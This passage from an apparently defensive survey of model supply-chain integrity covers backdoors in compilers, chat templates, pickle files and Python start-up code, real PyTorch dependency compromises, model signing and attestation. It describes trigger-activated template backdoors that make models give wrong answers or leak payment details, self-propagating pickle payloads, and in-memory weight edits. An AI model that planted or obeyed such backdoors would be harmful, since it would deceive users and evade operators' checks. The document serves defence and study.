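Finding the detector in the compiled model is also difficult. Clifford and colleagues used the reverse-engineering tool Ghidra to inspect a backdoored version of BERT, an older language model. The backdoor added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, in a program with tens of thousands of lines. It also added three functions whose names hinted at their purpose, but someone distributing a compiled model could remove those names. Ghidra already had to give generic names to 114 other functions.

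The original weights, training data and graph are clean, so checks on them find nothing. A digest of the compiled file doesn't help if the operator first recorded it after the compromised compiler had produced the file. Retraining or replacing the model doesn't help either, because the compiler can add the backdoor again. The baseline therefore has to include a digest of the compiler from a source the operator trusts.

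Even that would fail if the attacker had persuaded the compiler's maintainers to accept malicious code, for example as part of support for a new chip. Clifford and colleagues think only a line-by-line review of the source would then find it. They advise users of safety-critical models to reject models that somebody else has compiled. Another defence is to run every input twice, once with a little random noise, and look for large differences in the output. This doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise.

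### Instructions added by the chat template

An attacker who controls the chat template can change what the model reads. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* considers an attacker who downloads a popular GGUF model, edits only its template and uploads the result to a public hub. The upload would not look unusual, because publishers typically release full-precision weights and volunteers convert them into the smaller files that many people run.

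The altered template searches the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If it finds the phrase, it puts the attacker's instruction at the top of the prompt, in the section that models learn to treat as coming from the operator. Otherwise, it produces exactly the same text as the original template. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds.

The experiment covered 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, with a clean or altered template and with or without the trigger. The trigger was an ordinary request for precision, and the hidden instruction called for wrong but plausible answers. Average accuracy was 90 percent with the clean template and no trigger, and 15 percent with the altered template and the trigger. The trigger alone or the altered template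 alone changed accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on average. Without the trigger, the altered template produced the same prompts as the clean one, so any difference between those two conditions must have come from variation between runs.

When triggered, Llama-3.1-70B answered almost no questions correctly, while the Qwen models still answered 25 percent correctly on average. The errors were also hard to notice. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had wanted for him, a triggered model answered medicine instead of the priesthood. Users might type the trigger phrase on their own, so the attacker needs no contact with them.

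Other tests used an instruction to include a web address chosen by the attacker. No model included the address in the three control conditions. In the triggered condition, the models included a visible address 90 percent of the time on average, and one hidden in a comment 81 percent of the time.

The backdoor worked with all four serving programs tested (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), although the researchers compared them on only three of the 18 models. Attack success stayed within 5 percent of the llama.cpp results on average. This is expected because each program runs the template before the model receives its input, so switching programs offers little protection.

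The researchers then gave backdoored models tools, again testing only three models, in 3,868 episodes drawn from two public collections of agent tasks. In AgentDojo, which covers work such as banking and email, the attacker's goal succeeded in 61 percent of triggered episodes for Mistral-8B, 69 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and 19 percent for Qwen3-8B. Without the full backdoor condition, the rate was never above 0.8 percent. The researchers attribute Qwen's lower rate mainly to its long reasoning, which sometimes used up its token budget or focused only on the user's task, rather than to refusal.

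The results on Agent Security Bench, the other collection, were less uniform. Mistral-8B chose the attacker's tool in 83 percent of triggered episodes. GPT-OSS-20B did so in 33.5 percent, but it also chose that tool 17 percent of the time with a clean template and no trigger. The defences built into the two collections mostly failed because they target malicious text that arrives in emails, web pages or tool descriptions. One defence reduced Mistral-8B's rate to 36 percent, but it also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate tasks.

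In a smaller demonstration, a checkout form triggered a web-browsing agent to leak a test shopper's payment details. This happened in all four trials with the trigger and in none of the three without it. After leaking the details, the agent completed the purchase as usual, so the user would have seen nothing wrong.

*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently reports a similar weakness, with attack success rates of up to 100 percent in tests of six open and three closed models on five datasets. Its template adds the malicious instruction to every prompt and relies on the model to check for the trigger. An operator who logged the finished prompts could therefore find the instruction on the first request, whereas the conditional template described above would leave no trace in the log until somebody used the trigger.

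A template backdoor persists because it is part of the model file and runs on every request. It survives restarts and reloads, and anyone who copies the file copies the backdoor too. A digest of the whole file would reveal a change made on the operator's server after download, but not one made before. A better check for an earlier change is to extract the template and compare it line by line with the one in the original publisher's repository. This also works for quantized files, because quantization doesn't require changing the template's text.

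The comparison produces false alarms because organisations often edit templates to add their own instructions or safety rules, so somebody has to read the differences. As of April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates, which makes central review by a hub more realistic. Hugging Face's existing scans raised no warning about a backdoored copy of Phi-4 that the researchers uploaded. They propose scanning for templates that test a user's message for a particular string and then add an instruction, although an attacker could disguise both steps. Wang, Li and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether templates were malicious, and it found only a small fraction of the malicious ones.

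### Code that runs when a model loads

A pickle file can run code while it loads, so an attacker can add code that changes the model in memory without altering the weights stored in the file.

Such an attack normally disappears when the victim fine-tunes the model and saves it again, because the save function writes a new file without the attacker's instructions. *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a way around this that the firm named Sticky Pickle. When an infected file loads, its code hides a copy of itself inside the model object and attaches itself to Python's function for saving pickle files. The next time the user saves the model, the function writes a normal file and then adds the hidden code to it. The new file does the same on the next machine that loads it.

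This type of persistence is hard to detect with an integrity baseline. Fine-tuning is expected to change a model's digest, so the operator will record the infected file as the approved version. A list of known malicious digests won't work well either, because the code can encode itself differently each time it copies itself.

The most useful check comes before loading, when an operator can refuse pickle files or scan them for instructions a model doesn't need. Trail of Bits recommends its own scanner, Fickling, for people who must use the format, but also shows how to hide malicious code behind a call that harmless files make too. Moving to safetensors prevents new infections of this kind. However, a conversion tool that loads the old pickle file in the usual way runs the attacker's code first, and could then save altered weights in the safe format. Trail of Bits presents the pickle attack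 as a demonstration and does not report any attacker using it.

In 2024 researchers disclosed a similar problem with templates. In llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, a malicious chat template could run arbitrary code on the machine. The developers fixed this by restricting what a template could do, but the fix does not stop the template backdoors described above, which need only ordinary conditions and text.

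### Hooks, imports and start-up files

Hooks can change a model's behavior without any edits to its files. PyTorch, the most common library for building models, lets developers attach a function, called a hook, to a layer. The hook runs whenever the layer produces an output, and it can replace that output before the next layer receives it. An attacker could write a hook that returns the output unchanged until a trigger appears.

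Trail of Bits notes that an attacker who can run code in a Python process can hook any function in it, including those that load weights or read configuration. A hooked loading function could read a file with the correct digest but return different weights.

A hook lasts only as long as the running process, so the attacker needs other code to reattach it at every start. Python has several ways to do this.

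The simplest way to place a backdoor is through an import. When a program imports a package, Python runs the package's top-level code before the program calls any of its functions. Serving software imports many packages, and those import others. An altered file in one of them can attach a hook, or change the weights in memory once the model has loaded.

Python can also run code at start-up that no program has imported. According to the documentation for Python's *site* module, Python searches certain directories at start-up for files ending in ".pth". These files mainly list extra places to look for packages, but Python executes any line in them that begins with "import". It also tries to import two optional modules, sitecustomize and usercustomize, which let administrators and users adjust the interpreter. Code in any of these places runs whenever Python starts normally, even if the program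 never uses the package that installed it.

Warsaw (2026), in *PEP 829*, cites recent supply-chain attacks through ".pth" files as one reason for changing how Python runs package code at start-up. Python 3.15, released in October 2026, introduced separate ".start" files that name the functions to run. An auditor can now list those files to see which packages run code at start-up. Warsaw acknowledges that a malicious package can still name a malicious function. Python will also keep running the "import" lines in ".pth" files until version 3.18, when it will start ignoring them.

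A baseline for a Python server should therefore list every file in these directories with its digest, and any unlisted file should count as drift. One of the directories is usually in the user's home folder, which a check of the main installation would miss. File digests cannot reveal a hook that an attacker has attached directly to a running process. To find such a hook, the operator has to inspect the process and compare the functions attached to each layer with an approved list.

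### What real dependency attacks did

Two compromises of well-known machine-learning software show how malicious code reaches a server through its dependencies. The earlier one affected PyTorch's nightly builds, which are test versions released each day. These builds depended on torchtriton, a package that PyTorch hosted in its own index. In December 2022 somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index for Python. The installer gave PyPI priority, so people who installed a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package.

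According to PyTorch, the impostor contained a malicious program that collected information about the machine, including environment variables, which often hold passwords and access keys. It also read the user's SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the home directory, then sent everything out disguised as requests for internet addresses. The program ran only if code imported the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default. PyTorch's stable releases were unaffected. Wiz's *pytorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022) reports that the uploader later denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data.

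PyTorch told users to uninstall the package and clear the installer's cache, since a copy left there could have been reinstalled later. It also published the SHA-256 digest of the malicious program. Checking the package against a baseline of the genuine package's digests would have revealed the substitution immediately, although a team that installs a new build every day would have to keep that baseline up to date.

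In the more recent case, attackers published two malicious versions (2.6.2 and 2.6.3) of PyTorch Lightning, a library for organising training code, on PyPI on 30 April 2026. This time the package had the right name and came from the right place. In a notice reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026), its maintainer, Lightning AI, described the added code as consistent with credential harvesting. The company advised users to return to version 2.6.1, replace every credential that might have leaked and rebuild affected systems from a clean state. It was still investigating the cause when it last updated the notice on 12 May. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* attributes the attack to a compromised publisher account and adds that the malicious code published infected versions of other packages.

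SecHub's *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security* quotes an advisory saying that importing the library silently downloaded a JavaScript runtime and used it to execute a disguised 11.4-megabyte script. Comparing digests with version 2.6.1 would have shown a difference, but so would any legitimate update. Safety's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* found that 28 of the files that differed between 2.6.1 and 2.6.3 reflected only three months of normal development, so a reviewer would have had to separate the malicious changes from these.

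Neither PyTorch nor Lightning AI reported that the malicious code had changed a model's answers. The trigger-activated backdoors in graphs, compilers and templates are laboratory results, and the dependency attacks were thefts. But someone who steals the credentials for a model registry gains the write access that most of the laboratory attacks assume, and a library that can read every file in a user's account can often alter the model files too. So far, thieves have had an easier way to profit from that access than backdooring a model.

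The table lists what an operator would have to measure at each location, assuming the reference copy is itself clean.

| Location | What the attacker changes | Why the change persists | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation graph | Operations in the exported model | Conversion copies them, and fine-tuning changes only weights | Digest of the graph, or a comparison of its structure with the publisher's |
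| Compiler | Machine code produced from a clean model | The compiler adds the backdoor each time it runs | Digest of the compiler from a trusted source, or a source review if the official version is malicious |
| Chat template | The text the model reads | The template is part of the model file and runs on every request | Line-by-line comparison with the publisher's template |
| Pickle file | The model or the process, during loading | Sticky Pickle adds itself to each newly saved version | A scan for unexpected instructions before loading |
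| Python start-up file | Code that runs before the server's own | Python runs it at every normal start | A complete list of start-up files with digests, including the user's own directory |
| Dependency | A library that the server imports | It remains until someone replaces it, and the installer may keep a cached copy | Digests of reviewed package versions |
| Layer hook | A layer's output in memory | Other code attaches it again after each restart | A list of attached functions, taken from the running process |

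## The case for verifying signed files before loading

Backdoors are hard to find by testing a model because attackers work hardest on making the model behave normally. Checking the file's digest avoids this problem, since a changed byte changes the digest however normally the model behaves.

Most attackers who tamper with a model after its release have to change bytes in a file. A defender with a signed manifest can find any such change without knowing the trigger, understanding the model or running it. Verification also works against persistence, because a server that checks its files before every load will refuse a tampered file after each restart.

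Google, which helped build the main signing tool, thinks that signing a model during training and verifying it before every use would prevent most ways of compromising it in between. This assumes that the training infrastructure is sound.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

The main standard for signing model files is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry-backed group, developed it with Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, the company behind *ShadowLogic*. In April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced version 1.0 of the software in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. A specification of the file format followed in June.

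Signing starts with a digest of every file in the model's directory. Some of these files are very large, so the software can split them into chunks and hash the chunks in parallel. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, describe the method. If a file consists of chunks *C*₁ to *C*ₙ, each 1 GB by default, its digest is

*H*( *H*(*C*₁) ‖ *H*(*C*₂) ‖ … ‖ *H*(*C*ₙ) )

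where *H* is the hash function and ‖ here means joining values end to end. A changed byte in any chunk changes that chunk's digest, and therefore the digest of the file.

The software then writes each file's path and digest into a manifest and signs the manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains how the software packs the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them into one small file, normally called model.sig, which the publisher distributes with the model. Signing doesn't change the model's files, so the method works with any format.

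Signing a single manifest of the files ties them together as a set. If each file were signed separately, an attacker could combine the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another, and every signature would still be valid.

To verify a model, the operator's software checks the signature and the signer's identity, recomputes the digests and compares them with the manifest. In Red Hat's demonstration on Granite 3.2 2B, a small IBM model, verification succeeds on the signed copy but fails with "Signature mismatch" after somebody deletes the configuration file. The message doesn't include the missing file's name, so an operator would have to compare the recomputed digests with the manifest to find it.

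The operator must state in advance whose signature to accept, because anyone can sign a model. Attackers have published models on Hugging Face under names similar to those of well-known organisations, and they could sign these with their own accounts. A valid signature also doesn't show that the operator approved that version, since an older release can have a valid signature too. The operator's baseline should therefore record the approved digests as well as the trusted signer.

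### Identities and the transparency log

Signing traditionally requires publishers to keep a private key safe for years. Hugging Face has long let model publishers sign uploads with such keys, but fewer than 2 percent of models on the hub use the feature, according to research that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite. PyPI dropped a similar, little-used feature in 2023 because nobody could verify a significant portion of the signatures.

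OMS accepts long-lived keys, but its developers recommend Sigstore, a public software-signing service that removes the need to keep one. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft and receives a token that proves control of the account. The signing software generates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio. Fulcio returns a certificate that links the key to the account and typically expires after 10 minutes. The software signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in a public log called Rekor. It no longer needs the private key after that, so an attacker who later broke into the publisher's computer would have no signing key to steal.

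Users can still verify the model years later, because the log entry shows that the publisher signed it while the certificate was valid. The signing identity can also belong to an automated process. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a training pipeline that obtains its own certificate. An operator could then accept models signed by a company's pipeline and reject those signed from an employee's personal account.

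Rekor's log follows a precedent from web security. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise websites. The response was Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that site owners can search for wrongly issued certificates. Model publishers can likewise search Rekor for signatures wrongly made in their name.

Rekor is append-only, meaning that nobody should be able to remove or rewrite an entry unnoticed. It achieves this with a Merkle tree, a structure that combines digests in pairs until only one, the root, remains. Suppose the log has four entries, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The root is

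*H*( *H*( *H*(*a*) ‖ *H*(*b*) ) ‖ *H*( *H*(*c*) ‖ *H*(*d*) ) )

To prove that *c* is in the log, Rekor supplies *H*(*d*) and the combined value for *a* and *b*. A verifier can calculate the root from these and *c*, then check that it matches the published root. Even for a log with a billion entries, the proof needs only about 30 values, so it fits easily in model.sig and the verifier can check it offline.

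For a defender, the log's main use is to expose signatures the publisher didn't intend. A rogue employee who signs a model in the company's name has to leave a public entry, or verification will fail. Publishers can look for such entries with Sigstore's monitoring software. The log also makes it riskier to send one customer a backdoored version. Google writes that such "split-view" attacks are not possible with Sigstore, which seems too strong. A proof of inclusion shows that an entry exists, but it doesn't rule out another entry for the same version. Someone has to check the log for one, and Meiklejohn and colleagues claim protection against tampered models only if publishers monitor it.

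### When to sign and when to verify

The most detailed guidance comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose contributors include staff of Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Anthropic. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) treats each signature as a claim by a named party, for example that a model has a certain digest, that a certain process produced it from certain inputs, or that it achieved a certain benchmark score. The user decides whose claims to believe. If a claim turns out to be false, the signature shows who made it, and the user can stop trusting that party.

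CoSAI advises producers to sign model files as early as possible, ideally as soon as training creates them. Otherwise, an insider could alter the model and the publisher would sign the altered version. Anyone who fine-tunes or quantizes a model should sign the result as a new artifact. Users should verify a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before the server loads it into memory. CoSAI also wants hubs to verify uploads and suggests that operators combine signature checks with their own rules, such as a ban on pickle files.

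CoSAI's guidance describes three levels of maturity. An organisation at the first level signs each model as a single object. At the second, it links signatures into a chain so that a fine-tuned model refers back to its parent. At the third, signed records describe how developers made the model, and software enforces policy on those records automatically. CoSAI acknowledges that organisations at different levels will have to exchange models, so even a company with an advanced system will often receive only a basic signature.

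### What the manifest has to cover

The verifier in *BadEngram* identified exactly the six arrays that the attack had altered, the smallest of which had only 10,240 numbers. This precision requires a manifest with a digest of each array, because a digest of each shard would have identified only the affected shards. An investigator would then know which part of the model to examine.

Operators may be tempted to leave the memory component out of the manifest. *BadEngram* notes that they tend to treat memory tables as routine data, which they expect to update often and protect with weaker access controls than the backbone. Some pipelines refresh the tables automatically, and each refreshed table would fail verification unless the pipeline also signed it. If an operator excluded the table to stop these failures, an attacker could alter it without failing verification.

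HiddenLayer's researchers recommend hashing or signing the full ONNX graph to guard against graph backdoors such as *ShadowLogic*, so that any change to the graph's operations or their order invalidates the signature. They also propose a public registry of graph digests for well-known models and automatic comparisons whenever a company redeploys a model, with a person reviewing any difference.

A digest of the complete ONNX file already covers the graph, so a separate graph digest is useful mainly after fine-tuning. The registry would be hard to run because different export tools and settings can produce different graphs from the same model, and each graph would need its own entry. For future work, the researchers list tools for proving that two graphs are equivalent.

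The table compares several ways of choosing what to sign, for the case where the attacker tampers after signing and the chat template is in its own file.

| What the publisher signs | *BadEngram* on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | *ShadowLogic* | Altered chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory table only | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Backbone weights only | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| All weights | Exposed | Missed | Missed |
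| All weights and the graph | Exposed | Exposed | Missed |
| Every file in the release | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |

### How long hashing takes

A model with 70 billion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up 140 GB. If the disk supplies 2 GB per second and the processor can hash the data as fast as it arrives, the check takes 70 seconds. At 0.5 GB per second, it takes 280 seconds, or nearly five minutes.

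Meiklejohn and colleagues measured real models on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory:

| Model repository | Size | Time to hash | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.93 GB | 1.05 s | 28.5 GB/s |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 262.86 GB | 167.36 s | 1.57 GB/s |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,275.95 GB | 1,940.62 s | 1.17 GB/s |

The smallest model was processed about 18 times faster than the middle one because the operating system could keep its files in memory. The others were too large, so the machine had to read them from disk. At the speed measured for the middle model, the 140 GB example would take about 89 seconds. Signing added only about half a second, mostly for the call to Rekor, and checking a signature took about 6 milliseconds.

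These sizes include every file in the repository, but a server may need only some of them. CoSAI points out that separate digests let a user verify only the files in use, such as those in one of several available formats. This saves time, but it is safe only if the server cannot open the unchecked files.

An extra minute or two at startup is negligible for a server that runs for weeks, but more of a nuisance for a service that adds machines whenever demand rises. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes moving verification to the GPU.

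In a paper presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that attackers already exploit weaknesses in the supply of open models and that hubs should respond now. They cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, each of which could have let an attacker upload models under somebody else's name. Critics might reply that open models face more urgent problems, that any workable solution would be too expensive, and that the tools are changing too quickly to standardise. The paper addresses the last two objections. Its measurements are fairly persuasive on expense, since hashing a 1-terabyte file took 800 seconds, against 4,151 seconds just to save it. To deal with the changing tools, Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest leaving the frameworks alone and building signing into the hubs, which already know who is uploading. Models could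 then be signed by default on upload.

### Who signs and who checks

Adoption has gone furthest among publishers. According to CoSAI, every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has an OMS signature, although Sigstore dates the adoption to July. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's model hub, that signs models automatically during upload.

The signing software is still in development. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) was released on 10 October 2025 and was still the latest version in May 2026. Its package page classes the software as alpha, although its developers called version 1.0 stable. Red Hat's own build, updated on 27 April 2026 (PyPI, 2026), is labelled a technology preview.

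There is much less evidence that operators check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a July study of how servers obtain their models, reports that enforcement of these checks "remains manual". Kubernetes is software that starts and manages programs across many machines. Sigstore offers an add-on for it, the model validation operator, which adds a verification step before a model server starts, and Red Hat includes the add-on in one of its products. But it acts only on servers that somebody has labelled for checking, so an attacker could avoid the check by removing the label or finding a server that never had one.

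### Datasets and training records

A manifest can list any file, so a publisher can sign a dataset in the same way as a model. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) includes datasets among the files that one signature can cover, and *Sentry* authenticates datasets as well as models. Such a signature shows that the dataset has not changed since signing, but not that anyone used it to train the model.

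Closing that gap is harder. OMS reserves a section for extra information, which its developers plan to use for details such as training data and hardware, but those entries would still be the publisher's own statements. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* finds that current methods cannot efficiently bind signed records of training data to the resulting model.

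Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that a trainer publish a commitment, a single digest calculated from all the training data. The trainer could later prove that an item was or was not in the committed set without revealing anything else. A secret key determines each item's position in a Merkle tree, and the tree stores a digest of the item mixed with a random number. To prove absence, the trainer shows that the item's position is empty. Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds. An investigator who had found a poisoned document could ask the trainer to prove whether it was in a model's training data.

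Signed training records don't stop a dishonest trainer from committing to one dataset and using another. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest remedies. A regulator could inspect the data, or the trainer could work inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a machine that could attest to the commitment. A mathematical proof of the whole training run would be stronger, but they know of no proof system that works at the scale of large models. For now, signed training records are therefore more useful for investigating a known problem than for ruling one out.

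### Limits and replies

Supporters of signing admit that it cannot detect a backdoor that was in the model when the publisher signed it. They argue that the signature still identifies who released the model and exactly which files it contained, which speeds up the response once somebody finds the backdoor. Finding such a backdoor requires an audit of the model itself, so CoSAI tells producers to combine signing with testing.

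An attacker may also gain the authority to sign. Sigstore's short-lived keys leave little to steal, and CoSAI argues that an attacker would have to compromise both the system that produces the model and the one that issues certificates to stay hidden. This argument is weaker when the attacker controls an automated release pipeline, which can obtain a valid certificate in its own name. Sigstore's log would still record the release, but the entry would look much like a legitimate one.

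Converted models are a more practical problem, because the original publisher's signature doesn't cover a quantized GGUF file. The third party who converted it can sign the new file, but a malicious one can also sign a backdoored file. To check the conversion, somebody else has to repeat it and get the same bytes.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. All of them omitted the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, for which GGUF has no field. These settings matter because the conversion searches for the best scale for each small block of weights, and tiny differences in arithmetic can change which scale it picks.

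The problem looks fixable. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories whose publishers had disclosed more than most. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the files in Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format. After they added a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each array, seven of the eight files matched exactly on x86 processors and five on Arm processors. One compiler setting gave identical results on all the machines tested and made the model only 0.06 percent worse at predicting text. Liu and Tsai recommend that converters sign a manifest of all their inputs and settings.

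They also tested a looser check that tolerates small differences between two conversions. It could detect random tampering only when it changed more than about 0.2 percent of the weights, and it missed a targeted edit. Most of the weight-editing attacks described earlier changed far less than that, so requiring an exact match is much safer.

Finally, an attacker can act after the check. Verifying immediately before loading leaves less time to swap a file, but it does not protect against changes in memory or a hooked loading function that returns different weights. Supporters can reply that an attacker usually needs another file to reapply such a change after a restart, and that a manifest of the server's libraries and start-up files could expose that file. But OMS covers the model's directory, so the operator would have to build and maintain the wider manifest separately.

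## The case for measuring the running system

An attacker can alter a model in GPU memory after its files have passed every check, and the server may keep using that copy for weeks. Supporters of runtime measurement therefore want the baseline to cover the weights in memory, the code the process has loaded and the state of the hardware. They have to gather this evidence from a running machine that an attacker may already control.

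### Changing weights in GPU memory

In October 2026 the security company Stealthium published a laboratory demonstration of such an attack. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) ran a small language model from a checkpoint, a file of saved weights. They asked it the same question twice, using the same command, and got answers with very different meanings, although the checkpoint did not change between runs.

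The difference came from a malicious library that the program had imported. The library hooked into PyTorch so that its code ran when the program put the model into evaluation mode, a routine step before a model answers questions. If a certain environment variable was set, the library used ROME, the fact-editing method described earlier, to edit one of the model's weight matrices directly in GPU memory.

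Ordinary security software looks for processes that open files, start other programs or contact the network, and the edit did none of these. A GPU does work only when a program on the main processor sends it a request, called a launch, to run a kernel. Normal inference consists of a long stream of launches, and the edit only added more.

Stealthium's monitoring software records each launch and the Python code that requested it. On a model server, most launches should come from the serving code and the libraries it uses for arithmetic. A launch that comes from, say, a logging package and writes to a weight matrix would stand out. The company is also developing a method to detect changes to the weights and report the chain of function calls that caused them.

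This evidence comes from Stealthium, a vendor of GPU monitoring whose staff chose the attack, the model and the sensor. The attack is credible because ROME is public and any code inside a PyTorch process can alter the weights. The case for the detector is weaker, because catching one known edit to a small model gives little indication of how often the sensor would miss other attacks or raise false alarms. Legitimate software also changes weights in memory, for example when a server merges a LoRA adapter into the model.

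A manifest of the server's libraries would have exposed the malicious one, but some code never exists as a file. Stojaczyk and Tinoco cite a case investigated by the security firm Sysdig, in which a plugin for the chat interface Open WebUI hid its payload under 64 layers of encoding. Hashing the plugin could have shown that it was unapproved, but the decoded program ran only in memory, so there was no file of it to hash.

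The academic paper *ShadowScope* (2025) describes a related system that runs trusted kernels and records their timing, instruction counts and memory use through CUPTI, NVIDIA's profiling interface, then compares later runs with this record, one kernel at a time. The paper reports on a software version built for two NVIDIA GPUs and tested against four kinds of GPU attack. A monitor like this could detect the extra kernels that edit a weight matrix. It would probably not detect the edited matrix afterwards, since multiplying by altered numbers takes the same instructions and about the same time.

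An attacker with full control of a machine could also switch off the monitoring or feed it false readings. That is a particular worry for customers who rent their hardware. SecurityWeek's coverage of Stealthium quotes a warning that an attacker who compromised a node at a specialised GPU cloud could corrupt a customer's model "without anyone noticing".

### How a server proves what it started

Attestation is meant for customers who don't trust the machine's owner or its operating system. For example, a hospital that rents a GPU server to summarise patient notes might want to check, before sending any, that the server is running the approved software and model.

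The process begins with a measured start-up. The processor creates a protected virtual machine inside a trusted execution environment and computes a digest of its initial memory before any of its code runs. As further components start, the machine can add their digests to a register that software cannot set directly. Each addition replaces the old value *R* with

*R*′ = *H*( *R* ‖ *d* )

where *d* is the new component's digest. Every earlier digest affects the final value, and so does their order. Malware that starts later can add to the register but cannot remove the record of its own start.

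The start-up software then computes digests of the model's weight files and either compares them with approved values that are part of the measured software or adds them to the register.

The hospital's computer, acting as the verifier, then sends the server a random number called a nonce. The server's hardware returns a signed report. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, give its core as

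σ = Sign( *sk*; *m*, *n* )

in slightly adapted notation. Here *m* is the measurement, *n* is the nonce and *sk* is a private key protected by the hardware. The nonce is different each time, so an attacker cannot replay a report that the server produced before somebody tampered with it.

Finally, the verifier checks the signature using certificates from the hardware manufacturer, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares *m* with a reference value. The hospital sends the notes only if all three checks pass, and it sends them over an encrypted connection that ends inside the attested environment.

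The reference value is the integrity baseline in this scheme. Imamura (2026) notes in *Attestable Audit* that a verifier can calculate it independently if the program is public. For proprietary software, the verifier usually has to accept the developer's value. As with a signed manifest, a match doesn't rule out a backdoor in the approved program. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble raised essentially the same objection in 2004.

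Reference values must also account for harmless changes in hardware. An NVIDIA advisory on Hopper GPUs describes a repair procedure that permanently turns off faulty memory channels, which changes the GPU's measurements. Drivers older than version 550.127.05 did not recognise the repaired state, so healthy GPUs could fail attestation with a message about mismatched measurements. NVIDIA recommends updating the driver. Until then, an operator would need the GPU's repair history to tell this failure from a suspicious one.

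### A design that checks the model first

Many attestation systems measure the software but leave the model to a separate process. CORDE, a design that Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues published in November 2026 in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, connects the two. It was built to record every piece of user data that leaves a protected AI service. Users can rely on that record only if they know which software is handling their data, so the design needs a thorough attestation chain.

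The hardware attests to the virtual machine's image and to a configuration that fixes which containers (programs packaged with their libraries) may run, their start-up commands and their attached directories. One container holds the model's expected version and the digests of its files. The weights are too large to package conveniently, so the server downloads them separately. At start-up, a loader compares the downloaded weights, tokenizer and configuration with the stored digests, and lets vLLM load the model only if they match. Another check confirms that the GPU has passed its own attestation and is running in confidential mode.

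A user who verifies the service's measurement has therefore verified the model files too. To substitute other weights, an attacker would have to change the digests in the container, which would change the container's own digest and produce a measurement the user doesn't expect. The manifest needs no signature of its own, although the publisher's signature still helps whoever builds the container decide which digests to include.

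An operator who copies this design should confirm that the chat template is on the list. Each new model version also requires a new container image and a new reference value, which the operator has to publish before users connect.

Shiina and colleagues ran CORDE on Microsoft's Azure cloud with an NVIDIA H100 GPU and Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Tasks took 0.44 percent longer on average than in an otherwise similar confidential service. The extra time comes from recording disclosures. It excludes the time added by attestation and confidential computing, since both services used them.

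The containers that run the model have read-only system files and keep temporary files in memory, so an attacker who broke into one would find it hard to leave anything that survived a restart. But the loader checks the model only once. If an attacker later exploited a flaw in vLLM and edited the weights in memory, a new attestation report would still show the original measurements.

### One measurement or many

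The word "runtime" can be misleading here. Imamura describes Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture as the usual way to extend attestation beyond start-up. When a program accesses a file that the architecture's policy covers, the architecture computes a digest of the file, logs the digest and adds it to a protected register. A verifier can then accept only approved versions of a library, or reject versions with known flaws.

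With a policy that covered Python packages, this log would have revealed the malicious library in Stealthium's demonstration, but not the edit, because changing numbers in GPU memory does not open a file. To find the edit, the operator has to measure the weights again after loading.

Two systems proposed in 2021 check the weights of image classifiers while they run. RADAR divides the weights into groups, stores a two-bit checksum for each group and recomputes the checksums during inference. If a checksum doesn't match, RADAR sets that group's weights to zero, which limits the damage and lets the model keep working. HASHTAG estimates which layers are most sensitive to memory faults and hashes only those. Both systems were designed to stop attackers from ruining a model's accuracy by flipping a few bits. The backdoors described in this report could be in layers whose faults barely affect accuracy,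 which HASHTAG might not check.

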